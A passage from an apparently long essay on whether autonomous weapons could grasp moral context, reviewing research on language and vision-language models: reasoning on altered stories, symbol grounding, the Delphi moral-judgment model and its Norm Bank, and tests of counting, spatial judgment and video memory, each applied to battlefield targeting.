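Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column partly because it tended to assume a requirement even when there was none. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as people at telling whether there was a requirement. The human figures are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most of their raters agreed.

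Weapon testers would also need pairs like these, because if every test scene shows someone the weapon should spare, a weapon that never fires will score 100%. The two scenes in a pair would differ in one important detail, such as whether a crouching child is holding a toy car or a detonator.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose internal numbers are public. Someone who understood that the car had to be at the car wash would ignore the distance. But each model's preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and needing the car only increased the preference for driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

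Models often fail to use facts they know. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that hid an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among irrelevant numbers. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake only 54.8% of the time. The researchers had selected requests that made a model fail, so that figure doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Models that went along with an impossible request could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it separately. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried on anyway in 44% of the tasks. A weapon with this fault might correctly describe a soldier's raised hands and still recommend an attack.

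Wu and colleagues found that better prompts largely fixed the problem. But when Li and colleagues checked both halves of each pair, only one of twelve planned comparisons showed that a prompt helped, which suggests that many such prompts just make models more cautious.

### Has the weakness gone away?

None of these experiments with altered stories, riddles and errands included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. GPT-6.2 Astra was highly consistent on the Google DeepMind exam described earlier, though most of that exam's questions are of other kinds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A model could hardly score that high by repeating memorised answers.

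Other recent results are weaker. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) used 1,800 questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs. In September, without their extended reasoning modes, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each got about 59% right when prompted to reason step by step, and about 70% with a more structured method. A weapon would need this kind of reasoning to interpret a farmer who runs because he thinks a patrol has mistaken him for a bomber. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar details in documents with invented ones. All nine models it tested then did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, although the clear drops on arithmetic questions were only about 5% to 7%.

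The weakness Ullman found has shrunk a great deal since 2023 but has not disappeared. It varies so much between models and reasoning modes that a result for one is weak evidence about another.

### The symbol grounding problem

Even a model that passed every altered test might not understand what its words refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who spoke no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words. Harnad compared this to a "merry-go-round", as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts. A computer that only relates symbols to other symbols seems to be in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how its symbols could come to stand for things in the world.

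Harnad answered that some words have to get their meaning from seeing and handling things, and that other words can then build on those meanings. A child who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can learn "zebra" from a description. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls these direct and indirect grounding. Harnad also distinguishes a machine that can talk like a person from a robot that can also act like a person, and whose words would be connected to what it does. An autonomous weapon is closer to the robot, because it has sensors and acts on what they detect.

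*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies Harnad's problem to language models through a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it gradually learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

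The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with vague praise, because similar messages used to get similar replies. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks. Bender and Koller put a similar question to the language model GPT-2, and its output, "You're not going to get away with this!", was not useful either.

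"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) concludes that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which it defines as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. It also predicts that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

The bear turned out to be a poor test, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They can probably do this because people have written a great deal about surviving bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller could still argue that a good answer doesn't prove that the model connects the word "bear" with actual bears. But as models pass more tests, this argument becomes less useful for predicting which ones they will fail. It also concerns systems trained only on text, and developers now train most leading models on images and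 human feedback too.

### How a model's states might refer to things

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training can connect a model's internal states to the world. They start from the idea that what a state refers to depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why evolution preserved hearts. Similarly, a network's internal state could refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training preserved it for that reason.

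Text carries information about the world because people write about the world they live in. When people rate a model's answers and reward the true ones, training favours internal states that track the facts. For example, if raters reject an answer in which a toddler carries an artillery shell, the resulting change to the model depends partly on how heavy real shells are. Mollo and Millière think that some models can acquire this kind of reference to the world in limited areas even without ratings. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they don't claim the models understand language.

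This argument faces a difficulty because raters reward what they believe, which may be false. If the raters wrongly thought that a white flag always meant surrender, training would favour a state that tracked their mistaken belief. The connection to the world is therefore probably strongest where raters can easily check the facts.

Researchers can look for such states by training a simple program, called a probe, to read information from a network's internal numbers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two small models reading false-belief stories. They could separately read what the character believed and what was true. But the numbers representing the character's belief also shifted when the researchers changed wording that should not have mattered, so the models' internal states were brittle as well as their answers. These states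 tracked facts within a story, which is not yet evidence that they referred to anything outside it.

Another reply is that images, video and robots supply the link to the world that text lacks. Bender and Koller's octopus could not have picked out a coconut from a row of objects, but a vision-language model can do so in a photograph. Robots can also act and find out whether they were right. The roboticist Luc Steels titled a paper "The symbol grounding problem has been solved", and *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls the problem badly posed because it assumes that a machine starts with symbols its designers gave it.

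Models can still rely on familiar patterns when a test uses pictures. Fascendini and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Ullman showed vision-language models a drawing that resembled a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal. The lines in Ullman's drawing really were unequal, but the models still reported an illusion.

### Which kind of understanding the objection needs

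People who disagree about whether machines understand may mean different things by the word:

- **Awareness:** the machine has conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be that machine looking at the child by the road.
- **Reference:** it has internal states that stand for the child, the wire and the freshly dug earth.
- **Robust response:** it responds correctly across a wide range of changed circumstances.

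A weapon with robust response would change its assessment of Ramos's crouching child if he held a detonator instead of a toy, or if gunfire had just sent everyone running for cover, but not if he wore a different shirt or the sun went behind a cloud.

Being conscious and having thoughts about real things are not enough for choosing the right targets. The American soldiers who shot the girls cutting grass in Afghanistan were conscious, and their thoughts were about those girls and their sickles, but they responded wrongly to what was in front of them.

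It is harder to say whether awareness and reference are necessary. On the right-reasons argument, a weapon would need something like awareness, or at least mental attitudes, and no test of behaviour will satisfy the argument's defenders. But to answer the understanding objection, as set out at the start, a weapon need only grasp the morally relevant context. On Schieman's definition, that means picking out the relevant features and giving them their proper weight in a choice. A weapon that did this reliably for real children on real roads would seem to meet the requirement, whether or not it was conscious. It could do so only if its states were connected to children closely enough for the task, so success in the field would be evidence of whatever reference the task requires.

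A machine could produce the right responses by a trick. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give the example of the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead suggests that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detected a red dot would pass without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues conclude that giving the same answers as people is different from computing them in the same way. But the trick would fail if the dot were blue, or if the robot saw a red dot on someone else. Robust response therefore rules out tricks of this sort, provided that testers change enough of the circumstances.

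Brittleness matters even to someone who cares only about who gets killed. Suppose a weapon is wrong about 1% of ordinary scenes but half of those with an unusual detail. If testers use only ordinary scenes, they will expect one mistake in a hundred. If one scene in ten on the battlefield has an unusual detail, the weapon will make almost six mistakes in a hundred. An enemy who discovers which details cause it to make mistakes can make them more common.

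Grounding matters to a commander only if it helps to predict mistakes. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail where one has to picture a room. In its simplest version, this predicts that training on images should help, but there is already some evidence against that. GPT-5 and Claude, which had trained on images as well as text, did little or no better on the questions about moved objects than DeepSeek R1, which works only with text. Training on pictures may not be enough, and a model that had learned by moving real objects might do better. If it made the same mistakes just as often as an ungrounded model, the commander would have no reason to care that it was grounded.

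## Delphi and learning moral common sense from crowds

A weapon could correctly identify what everyone in a street was doing and still judge them wrongly, for example by treating a boy forced to carry a bomb like a volunteer. If the anti-codifiability thesis is right, programmers cannot prevent this by writing down rules. But a machine might learn from examples of what people approve of and condemn.

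The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021 for anyone to question. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it to predict what people would think of everyday acts, from skipping work to killing a bear (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme funded part of the research.

### The Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of about 1.7 million moral judgments that the team assembled from five existing collections:

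- Social Chemistry contains rules of thumb that paid online workers wrote about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from an advice column or from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A typical rule joins a judgment, "it's rude", to an act, "running the blender at 5am".
- ETHICS contains short descriptions of acts. Its makers left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing.
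- Moral Stories contains stories in which a character can get what they want in a moral or an immoral way.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts that workers checked for offensive content.
- Scruples contains pairs of acts, and workers chose the less ethical act in each pair.

The Norm Bank is less varied than its 1.7 million items suggest. About 1.45 million came from Social Chemistry, which has only 292,000 rules of thumb. The team used software to make more items from these rules by turning statements into questions, adding background and reversing judgments. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false claim that doing so is rude, and paired that claim with the answer "no, it is kind".

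Delphi takes input in two main formats. In the free-form format, the user describes an act, and Delphi labels it good, bad or a matter of discretion and adds a short phrase such as "it's irresponsible". In the yes/no format, the user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi answers yes or no. The team also trained it to compare two acts, but did not intend people to use it that way.

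Many items add detail in layers. One series begins with Mike going to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. The next version adds that he is frustrated because he failed a big test, and the last adds that he wants to release his frustration physically.

### Training and scores

The team built Delphi on UNICORN, the model described earlier that was trained on six common-sense tests. They reasoned that moral judgment often needs everyday knowledge. For example, someone who doesn't know what electric sockets do can't tell whether it is all right to ask a child to touch one with a coin. Training on the Norm Bank then took about three days.

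The training on common-sense tests mattered very little. When the team skipped it and started from T5, the Google language model on which UNICORN was based, none of Delphi's automatic scores fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. Either T5 already contained most of the knowledge needed to answer these moral questions, or answering them didn't take much knowledge.

Complicated examples helped more than simple ones. The team trained one copy of a smaller model on simple acts such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture was only a seventh of the size of the simple set, but the model trained on it was more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.1%.

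The team scored the finished system on 1,000 questions in each main format. Three online workers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. The team also tested general language models on the same kind of question, sometimes giving them a few worked examples first. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the research, added two newer models.

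| Model | Score on the Norm Bank | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% | both papers |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% | both papers |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 82.8% | both papers |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% | 2025 paper |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% | 2025 paper |

Jiang and colleagues posted the preprint in 2021 and later revised it. The revised preprint and the 2025 paper both report a score of 92.8% for Delphi and emphasise the contrast with GPT-3's 60.2%. That comparison is not quite fair, because Delphi's score is an average of workers' ratings, while the 60.2% is an average of two automatic scores. GPT-3's average from the workers' ratings was 82.8%. Workers may also accept an answer as plausible that they would not have given themselves. On the stricter test of choosing the same label as the original workers (good, bad or discretionary), Delphi scored 80.4% and GPT-3 about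 50%. A program that always chose the most common label would have scored 40.6%.

Delphi was also trained on more than a million items from the same source as the test, and GPT-4 was not, which gave Delphi an advantage unrelated to moral insight. Some of GPT-4's "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements with the workers. The scores show that Delphi was good at predicting what one group of people would say, but not that it judged better than GPT-4.

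### Verdicts that changed with the details

Delphi was most impressive when someone added a detail that changed the moral situation.

| Act | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Speaking loudly in a library | It's rude |
| Speaking loudly in a library because it's on fire | It's okay |
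| Speaking loudly in a library because you lied to others that it's on fire | It's rude |

A program that always treated "child" or "fire" as an excuse would have got the third and sixth of these wrong. The team wrote 259 such situations by hand, and Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. That was 16.1 points better than GPT-3 with 30 examples and 13.3 points better than GPT-3 with three, which for some reason did better on this test.

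Other details changed the verdict when they should not have. According to the preprint, Delphi rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay, and genocide as wrong but genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay. Phrases such as "creates jobs" presumably appeared mostly beside good acts in the Norm Bank, and Delphi had learned to respond to them without weighing the jobs against the deaths.

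Members of the public quickly found more failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes Delphi's answers about buying Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocide answers. The website added a disclaimer within days and soon required users to tick three boxes before asking a question.

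The team had admitted some weaknesses from the start. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying Delphi struggled with unlawful acts. For example, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though an emergency might. A weapon would have to make similar distinctions, because "it will shorten the war" can make almost any attack sound better. If a weapon's moral judgment depended on the wording of its orders, an officer could get approval for a bad attack by describing it favorably.

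### The case against averaging

Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to Delphi within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They developed their criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), where they argue that such a model would be unsafe "at any accuracy".

Talat and colleagues' central objection is that averaging opinions does not reveal what is right. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average may be very close, because the ox has a true weight and the errors cancel out. Moral errors need not cancel out, because a whole population can share a prejudice. They cite discrimination against Roma people in parts of Europe, where a majority may approve of it, and the past acceptance of slavery. People changed their minds about slavery through argument, which is not possible with an average of opinions.

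The crowd Delphi learned from was also narrow. In the original collections that recorded who the workers were, the workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Three of the five collections drew largely or entirely on the same Reddit forum. Not all the judgments were moral ones, either. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but not a reason to think the drinker a bad person.

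Talat and colleagues also worry about the authority such a system seems to have. Each worker who supplied judgments could have defended or withdrawn them, but Delphi recombined them into new verdicts that no worker had given or could answer for. In a weapon, this would make blame even harder to assign. An officer might defend an unlawful killing by saying that the system reflected the moral views of thousands of people, although none of them had considered that attack.

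The critics instead propose making machines safe without giving them moral judgment, in the way that a seat belt makes a car safer. For weapons, the equivalent would be limits on where, when and against what they can operate, similar to those the ICRC proposes for weapons that attack objects.

### The reply, and two later versions

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi more modestly in the 2025 paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, they say it predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, whereas in the later paper they describe its predictions as matching the workers' labels. They also acknowledge in the later paper that the workers were mainly educated, white Americans, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should act.

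Jiang and colleagues still defend learning from crowds. Researchers who program a machine with moral principles have to choose them, and so impose their own values on everyone else. Collecting many people's judgments reduces that influence but doesn't remove it. They also think critics exaggerate moral disagreement, since research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between societies.

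The Delphi team takes its general approach from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. Twenty years later he added that moral theory must "work from both ends", with general principles correcting popular judgments where those are unjust. The original Delphi relied only on people's judgments, so the team built two versions that moved towards using general principles as well.

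The first, Delphi+, was an attempt to reduce prejudice. To measure the problem, the team had combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they were about poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. This pattern is worrying for a weapon, since wars often take place in poor countries and in the Middle East. The team then chose about 78,000 questions that the public had asked Delphi, many of them about race or gender, and had workers correct the answers. After extra training on the corrected answers, the error rate fell to 0.7%.

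The second version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines the trained network with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given "mass genocide for greater good", it works in four steps:

1. It rewords the sentence and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these and applies Gert's rules to them.
3. It looks for verdicts that contradict each other, and searches for the largest set that is as consistent as possible. Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence and its rewordings count three times as much as the others.
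4. It takes a majority vote of the verdicts that remain.

Delphi alone gave this sentence a neutral verdict, and the hybrid gave it a negative one. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of hard questions from the public, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank questions. An engineer can also see which verdicts led to the hybrid's result, which would help in investigating an unlawful attack.

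These changes correct some of the prejudiced and absurd answers, but they don't answer the objection to averaging, because the corrections in Delphi+ came from more paid workers and the team chose Gert's rules only as a demonstration. Jiang and colleagues can reply that Delphi merely describes what people think, which is a reasonable defence of a research project. A weapon's designer could not use that defence, because the weapon would use its model's prediction of what people would approve to decide whether to fire.

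The crowd's judgment matters less where the law already gives an answer. The law forbids killing a soldier who has surrendered, for example. The crowd would have more influence on questions of proportionality, where the law gives no formula, and online workers who have never seen a battle seem a poor choice to judge those.

### Who writes the sentence?

Whoever wrote Delphi's sentences had already picked out the facts that mattered, as in the written tests of common sense. "Killing a bear to save a child" even states the killer's purpose, which an onlooker would have to infer. Delphi's tests therefore covered only the weighing of relevant features, which is half of moral understanding as Schieman defines it.

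In combat, picking out the relevant features is often the hard part. Suppose an enemy soldier is bending down with a rifle in his hands. "Shooting an enemy soldier who is holding a rifle" accurately describes an attack on him, and perhaps so does "shooting an enemy soldier who is laying down his rifle to surrender". A model could judge both sentences correctly, but the soldier would still die if the weapon's software had given it the first description.

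Talat and colleagues similarly object that Delphi makes ethical judgments "in a vacuum". They add that it may be impossible to know in advance which parts of the context a moral decision will require. In an experiment they cite, people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. So even a perfect prediction of what people would say about a sentence might not match what they would do in the situation it describes.

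General language models seem to have the same weakness. In research presented in 2026, six leading models generally did better than non-experts on the kind of short moral story that such studies normally use. When the researchers wrote new stories that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, the result reversed. The models had evidently done well on the usual stories partly because the relevant features were easy to find.

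A vision-language model could look for the relevant features itself. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) tested this in May 2024, in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, with 12 computer-generated pictures of life at home, such as a child crying alone and a pot boiling over. They asked 14 people to name the relevant element in each picture and took the most common answer as the right one. They then asked five models what needed attention. The best model, LLaVA 34B, matched the human answer 42% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 33% of the time. One model responded to a picture of a man crouching in the shower in tears with an answer about keeping the bathroom clean.

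These scores understate how well the models did, because the people also disagreed with each other. For a picture of a dog being sick on a carpet, only five of the 14 people gave the most common answer, which concerned the dog's health. Others mentioned the dog itself, the stain or the quality of the picture, or thought nothing was relevant. Some of the models' answers that were scored as wrong were also more perceptive than the standard. For example, a few models' answers included a man smoking near a child, which most of the people had not mentioned.

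The experiment is too small and too old to show what models can do now, but it shows how hard such a test is to design. If the right answer is whatever most onlookers notice, a model is marked down for identifying something they missed. The soldiers who mistook the girls' sickles for weapons would have agreed about what mattered in that field, even though they were wrong.

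## What vision-language models see and miss

A model can notice a man smoking near a child only if it has a usable record of the man, the child and the distance between them. The software that turns a picture into tokens keeps some kinds of detail better than others. In 2026 researchers measured what gets lost by asking questions that most adults find easy, such as how many objects a picture shows, which objects are behind others, and what happened earlier in a video. An autonomous weapon in a street would have to answer the same questions about people.

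### From picture to tokens

Detail can be lost before the image reaches the language model. Software often shrinks a large picture to keep the number of patches manageable, and some models then merge neighbouring patches. In Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, as Pang, Hou and colleagues explain in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026). A frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high therefore becomes about 2,000 tokens, and about two of them cover a man 60 pixels tall at the far end of the street. Those two tokens have to contain nearly all the model's information about his hands, his clothes and whatever he is carrying.

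A token is a long list of numbers that can hold a lot of detail, but training determines which details it holds. Many vision encoders learn by matching pictures to captions. The caption "children playing in the street" fits a picture of five children as well as a picture of seven, wherever in the street they are. Training on such captions therefore does little to make the encoder record exact counts and positions. The projector, which converts the encoder's output for the language model, can lose more detail if it was trained mainly on similar captions.

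Models lose further information with video because they usually receive only a sample of the frames. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave most of its models 128 frames from stretches of video that averaged nearly nine minutes. That is about one frame every four seconds, which leaves enough time for a soldier to drop a rifle and raise both hands between frames.

*Vision language models are blind*, a 2024 paper by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, drew attention to such losses. Leading models of the time often failed to detect whether two circles overlapped or to count how many times two lines crossed. The title is an exaggeration, since the same models could describe ordinary photographs quite well.

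### How many people?

Proportionality depends partly on how many civilians an attack would kill. In Wood's command centre example, up to 20 civilian deaths were acceptable, so software that counted 15 civilians where there were 25 could make an unlawful attack look lawful.

Models count fairly well when the objects are separate and in plain view. SpatialGen-Bench, a test of spatial abilities published in July in *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), includes 40 counting questions. GPT-5.4 got 80% of them right, and people got them all right. By September, according to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models all performed well on difficult counting tasks.

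Counting stacked objects is much harder for these models. In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) borrowed a task from a psychological test for children. Each picture shows a stack of identical boxes or cans, and the viewer must count them all, including any hidden ones that must be there to hold up the rest. People answered correctly 82.1% of the time. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 17.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 14.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 14.1% and GPT-5.4 8.3%. With five answers to choose from, people scored 86.2% and the models scored between 19.5% and 20.7%, no better than guessing.

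The models failed on the visible boxes as well as the hidden ones. When asked to count only the visible boxes, people were right 76.8% of the time and the best model 19.2%. Giving the boxes different colours, which made them easier to tell apart, raised three models' total scores only from about 15% to between 21% and 25%.

The models had instructions to answer in as few words as possible, which may have kept them from working through the picture. When Rim and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to count the parts of a stack in order before giving a total, its score rose from 2.9% to 62.6%. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from how the models are trained.

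Models also struggle to count objects in moving scenes. In *CountVideoBench* (October 2026), twenty people counted objects of a given kind in 104 short videos and were exactly right 90.8% of the time. The best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 26.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 22.1% of the time. People had the advantage of watching for as long as they liked, while the models received only ten frames. But the people's accuracy shows that the objects could be counted, which would matter to a commander if a model had undercounted a family leaving a house.

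### Why models miscount

A model that miscounts objects may have failed to pick them out, lost track of the quantity, or had the quantity but failed to turn it into a number. Pang and colleagues separated these possibilities by having models count the black stones among white ones in pictures of the board game Go.

They built a small model from scratch to control everything it learned. They trained it to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures had at most 49 black stones. They also trained a probe to detect, from the vision encoder's output, whether each token contained a black stone. Adding up the probe's detections gave the right total even for boards with 120 stones. The model itself was perfect up to 49 stones and always wrong from 50 onwards, although it could still count 75 characters in a line of text.

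The probe shows that the encoder represented the stones separately, but not that the model had any sense of the total, because the researchers did the adding. To test for that, they showed the model a board and a string of characters and asked whether the two numbers matched. For boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though it couldn't name the totals.

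Pang and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs in the last step, when the model turns a quantity into a number word. They report the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized model, along with some small errors in perception. But every stone in the experiment was the same size and fitted exactly into one token, whereas people in a crowd overlap and spread across several tokens, so perception probably causes a larger share of the errors on a real street than it did on the board.

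If the last step is the problem, pointing at each object might help, as it helps children. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested this by letting models mark the picture while they counted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 25.2% to as much as 45.5%. Qwen3-VL-32B hardly improved, from 32.2% to 35.7% at best, and its average error at least doubled with most of the marking tools, apparently because it also marked badly.

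The small model's sudden collapse at 50 stones should worry a weapons tester more than its average score. Anyone who tested it only on boards with fewer than 50 stones would have called it perfect. A weapon's model might count small groups correctly in every trial and then fail on the first large crowd.

### Who is behind whom?

A soldier about to fire has to know whether someone is standing behind the target. It also helps to know what other people can see. A farmer who runs from a patrol may be afraid of it, but only if he could see it from where he stood.

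SpatialGen-Bench tests such skills with 470 questions in 14 groups. GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% overall and people scored 87.8%, but the gap varied widely between groups. GPT-5.4 and people both scored 83.3% on choosing a route. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on judging which of two points was nearer to the camera, while people scored 100%. It fell furthest behind people on questions that required taking a different viewpoint, getting 11 of 35 right while people got 32.

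It also got 15 of 35 right when asked whether a statement such as "The car is in front of the cat" was true. Random guessing would get 17 or 18 on average. People agreed with the expected answer 31 times, even though "in front of" can mean either nearer to the camera or on the side that the cat is facing.

With so few questions in each group, the percentages are only rough estimates, but a difference of 21 questions out of 35 is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer without explaining their reasoning, which probably lowered some scores.

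Some of GPT-5.4's errors may have come from having to answer in words. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT Image 2, which answers by drawing on the picture, for example shading near things differently from far things. It did worse overall but solved 37% of the questions GPT-5.4 got wrong. The two systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that drawing was the reason. But the result suggests that having two systems check each other's answers would catch mistakes that either would make alone.

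### Who moved first?

A man's running can mean something different before an explosion than after it. To tell which came first, a model has to retain information about events that are no longer in view and put them in the right order.

OVO-S-Bench tests memory of this kind, though mostly for places rather than people's actions. Its 1,680 questions are about videos that people filmed while walking through buildings, touring cities, driving or doing everyday tasks. The video stops at the moment of the question, so the model cannot look ahead. Some questions ask what is in view, and others ask which room came first, whether the camera has been in this place before, or how the rooms fit together on a map.

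Gemini 3.1 Pro led the 38 models with 59.2% in June 2026, and GPT-5.4 scored about 51%. Guessing gave 31.3%. People scored 92.2% when they could rewatch the video, and 86.6% when they had to answer from memory without knowing the question in advance. Most models did worst on the map questions. A model with this weakness might fail to infer that the alley where a gunman disappeared leads to the courtyard where children are playing.

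Missing frames explain little of the gap. Li and colleagues gave five models 128 frames, all from the part of the video that contained the answer, and no model improved by more than 0.3 percentage points. This may not hold for gestures that last a second or two, since the test concerns the structure of scenes rather than people's actions. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 examine the reasoning behind wrong answers. In several of the models, 60% to 80% of the mistakes were based on something the video didn't show or on general assumptions about the world. A weapon that classified men as fighters because they were running towards a crate would be making the second kind of mistake.

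Following a person also takes some intuitive physics. If a gunman walks behind a bus, a system tracking him has to understand that he still exists, and that a woman who comes out at the other end is someone else. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta tested this knowledge in 2025 with IntPhys 2, a set of computer-generated videos in which some events are impossible, such as an object vanishing while it is out of sight. Most models did no better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones, while people were nearly always right. The models tested are now several generations old.

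### What has changed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5

Some of these weaknesses have shrunk or disappeared. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra matched people at reasoning about positions in a flat picture, with a score of 96.0, and beat specialised programs at detecting objects and tracing their outlines. The model had more room to improve on logic puzzles that depend mostly on looking. For Gemini 4, the nearest evidence is the Google DeepMind exam described earlier, which included many picture questions. Gemini 4 Neon did better on that exam than the human raters.

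In November, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *FlowBench*. They showed the models a picture, described a movement that had not happened yet, and asked about the result, such as whether a cup moved 12 centimetres to the right would hide the spoon. One set of pictures came from videos of real robots working at tables, and the other from simulated rooms. The table gives the scores on the six kinds of question that both sets share, and the average for each whole set.

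| Question about the scene after the move | People, real | GPT-6 Astra, real | People, simulated | GPT-6 Astra, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which landmark is nearest? | 87.8% | 93.5% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Which three objects are closest? | 87.2% | 95.4% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| How many objects are within a given distance? | 63.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| Is it to the left or the right? | 86.7% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 98.0% |
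| Is it within a given distance of an object? | 81.0% | 88.6% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| Does one object hide another? | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 73.9% |
| All questions | 77.2% | 89.9% | 64.2% | 60.2% |

On the real pictures, GPT-6 Astra beat the combined human score in every category, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.9%. On the simulated pictures, people averaged higher than every model that had not been trained on the task. That lead is uncertain because it rests on only 120 human answers, and the true human average could plausibly be from 55% to 72%.

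People and models also answered different questions. Of the 1,083 questions in the real set, people answered 240, GPT-6 Astra answered half, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered a fifth. If people got harder questions, that would explain part of the difference, so Liu and colleagues call the comparison indicative. A gap of almost 13 points is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the smaller gaps in single categories may not be reliable.

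The questions also suited machines in some ways. Many required judging distances in centimetres from one picture, which two of the twelve volunteers said felt unnatural. People often answered as if nothing had moved, which looks more like inattention than an inability to see. The robot videos are public, so the models may have been trained on them. A table with a few objects near the camera is also a much simpler scene than a street.

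Even so, the result counts against one explanation for the failures on altered stories. De Haan and colleagues suspected that models go wrong when they have to picture a room. Liu and colleagues checked this by also showing models the real scene after the move, so they didn't have to picture it. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 3.1 points and that of Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest reasoning effort, by only 1.4. These models can apparently work out how a scene will look after one object slides across a table almost as well as they can see it in a picture. The test didn't include turning objects, sequences of moves or people.

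The best models are therefore no longer generally weak at judging positions in a single clear picture or counting separate objects. They are still weak at judging distances across a simulated room from one picture, though people find this difficult too. The large gaps on stacked boxes, other viewpoints and long videos are harder to interpret, because researchers measured them on models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and they may be much smaller for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone citing these gaps against a weapon built on a newer model should rerun the tests first.

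### Failing to see or failing to reason

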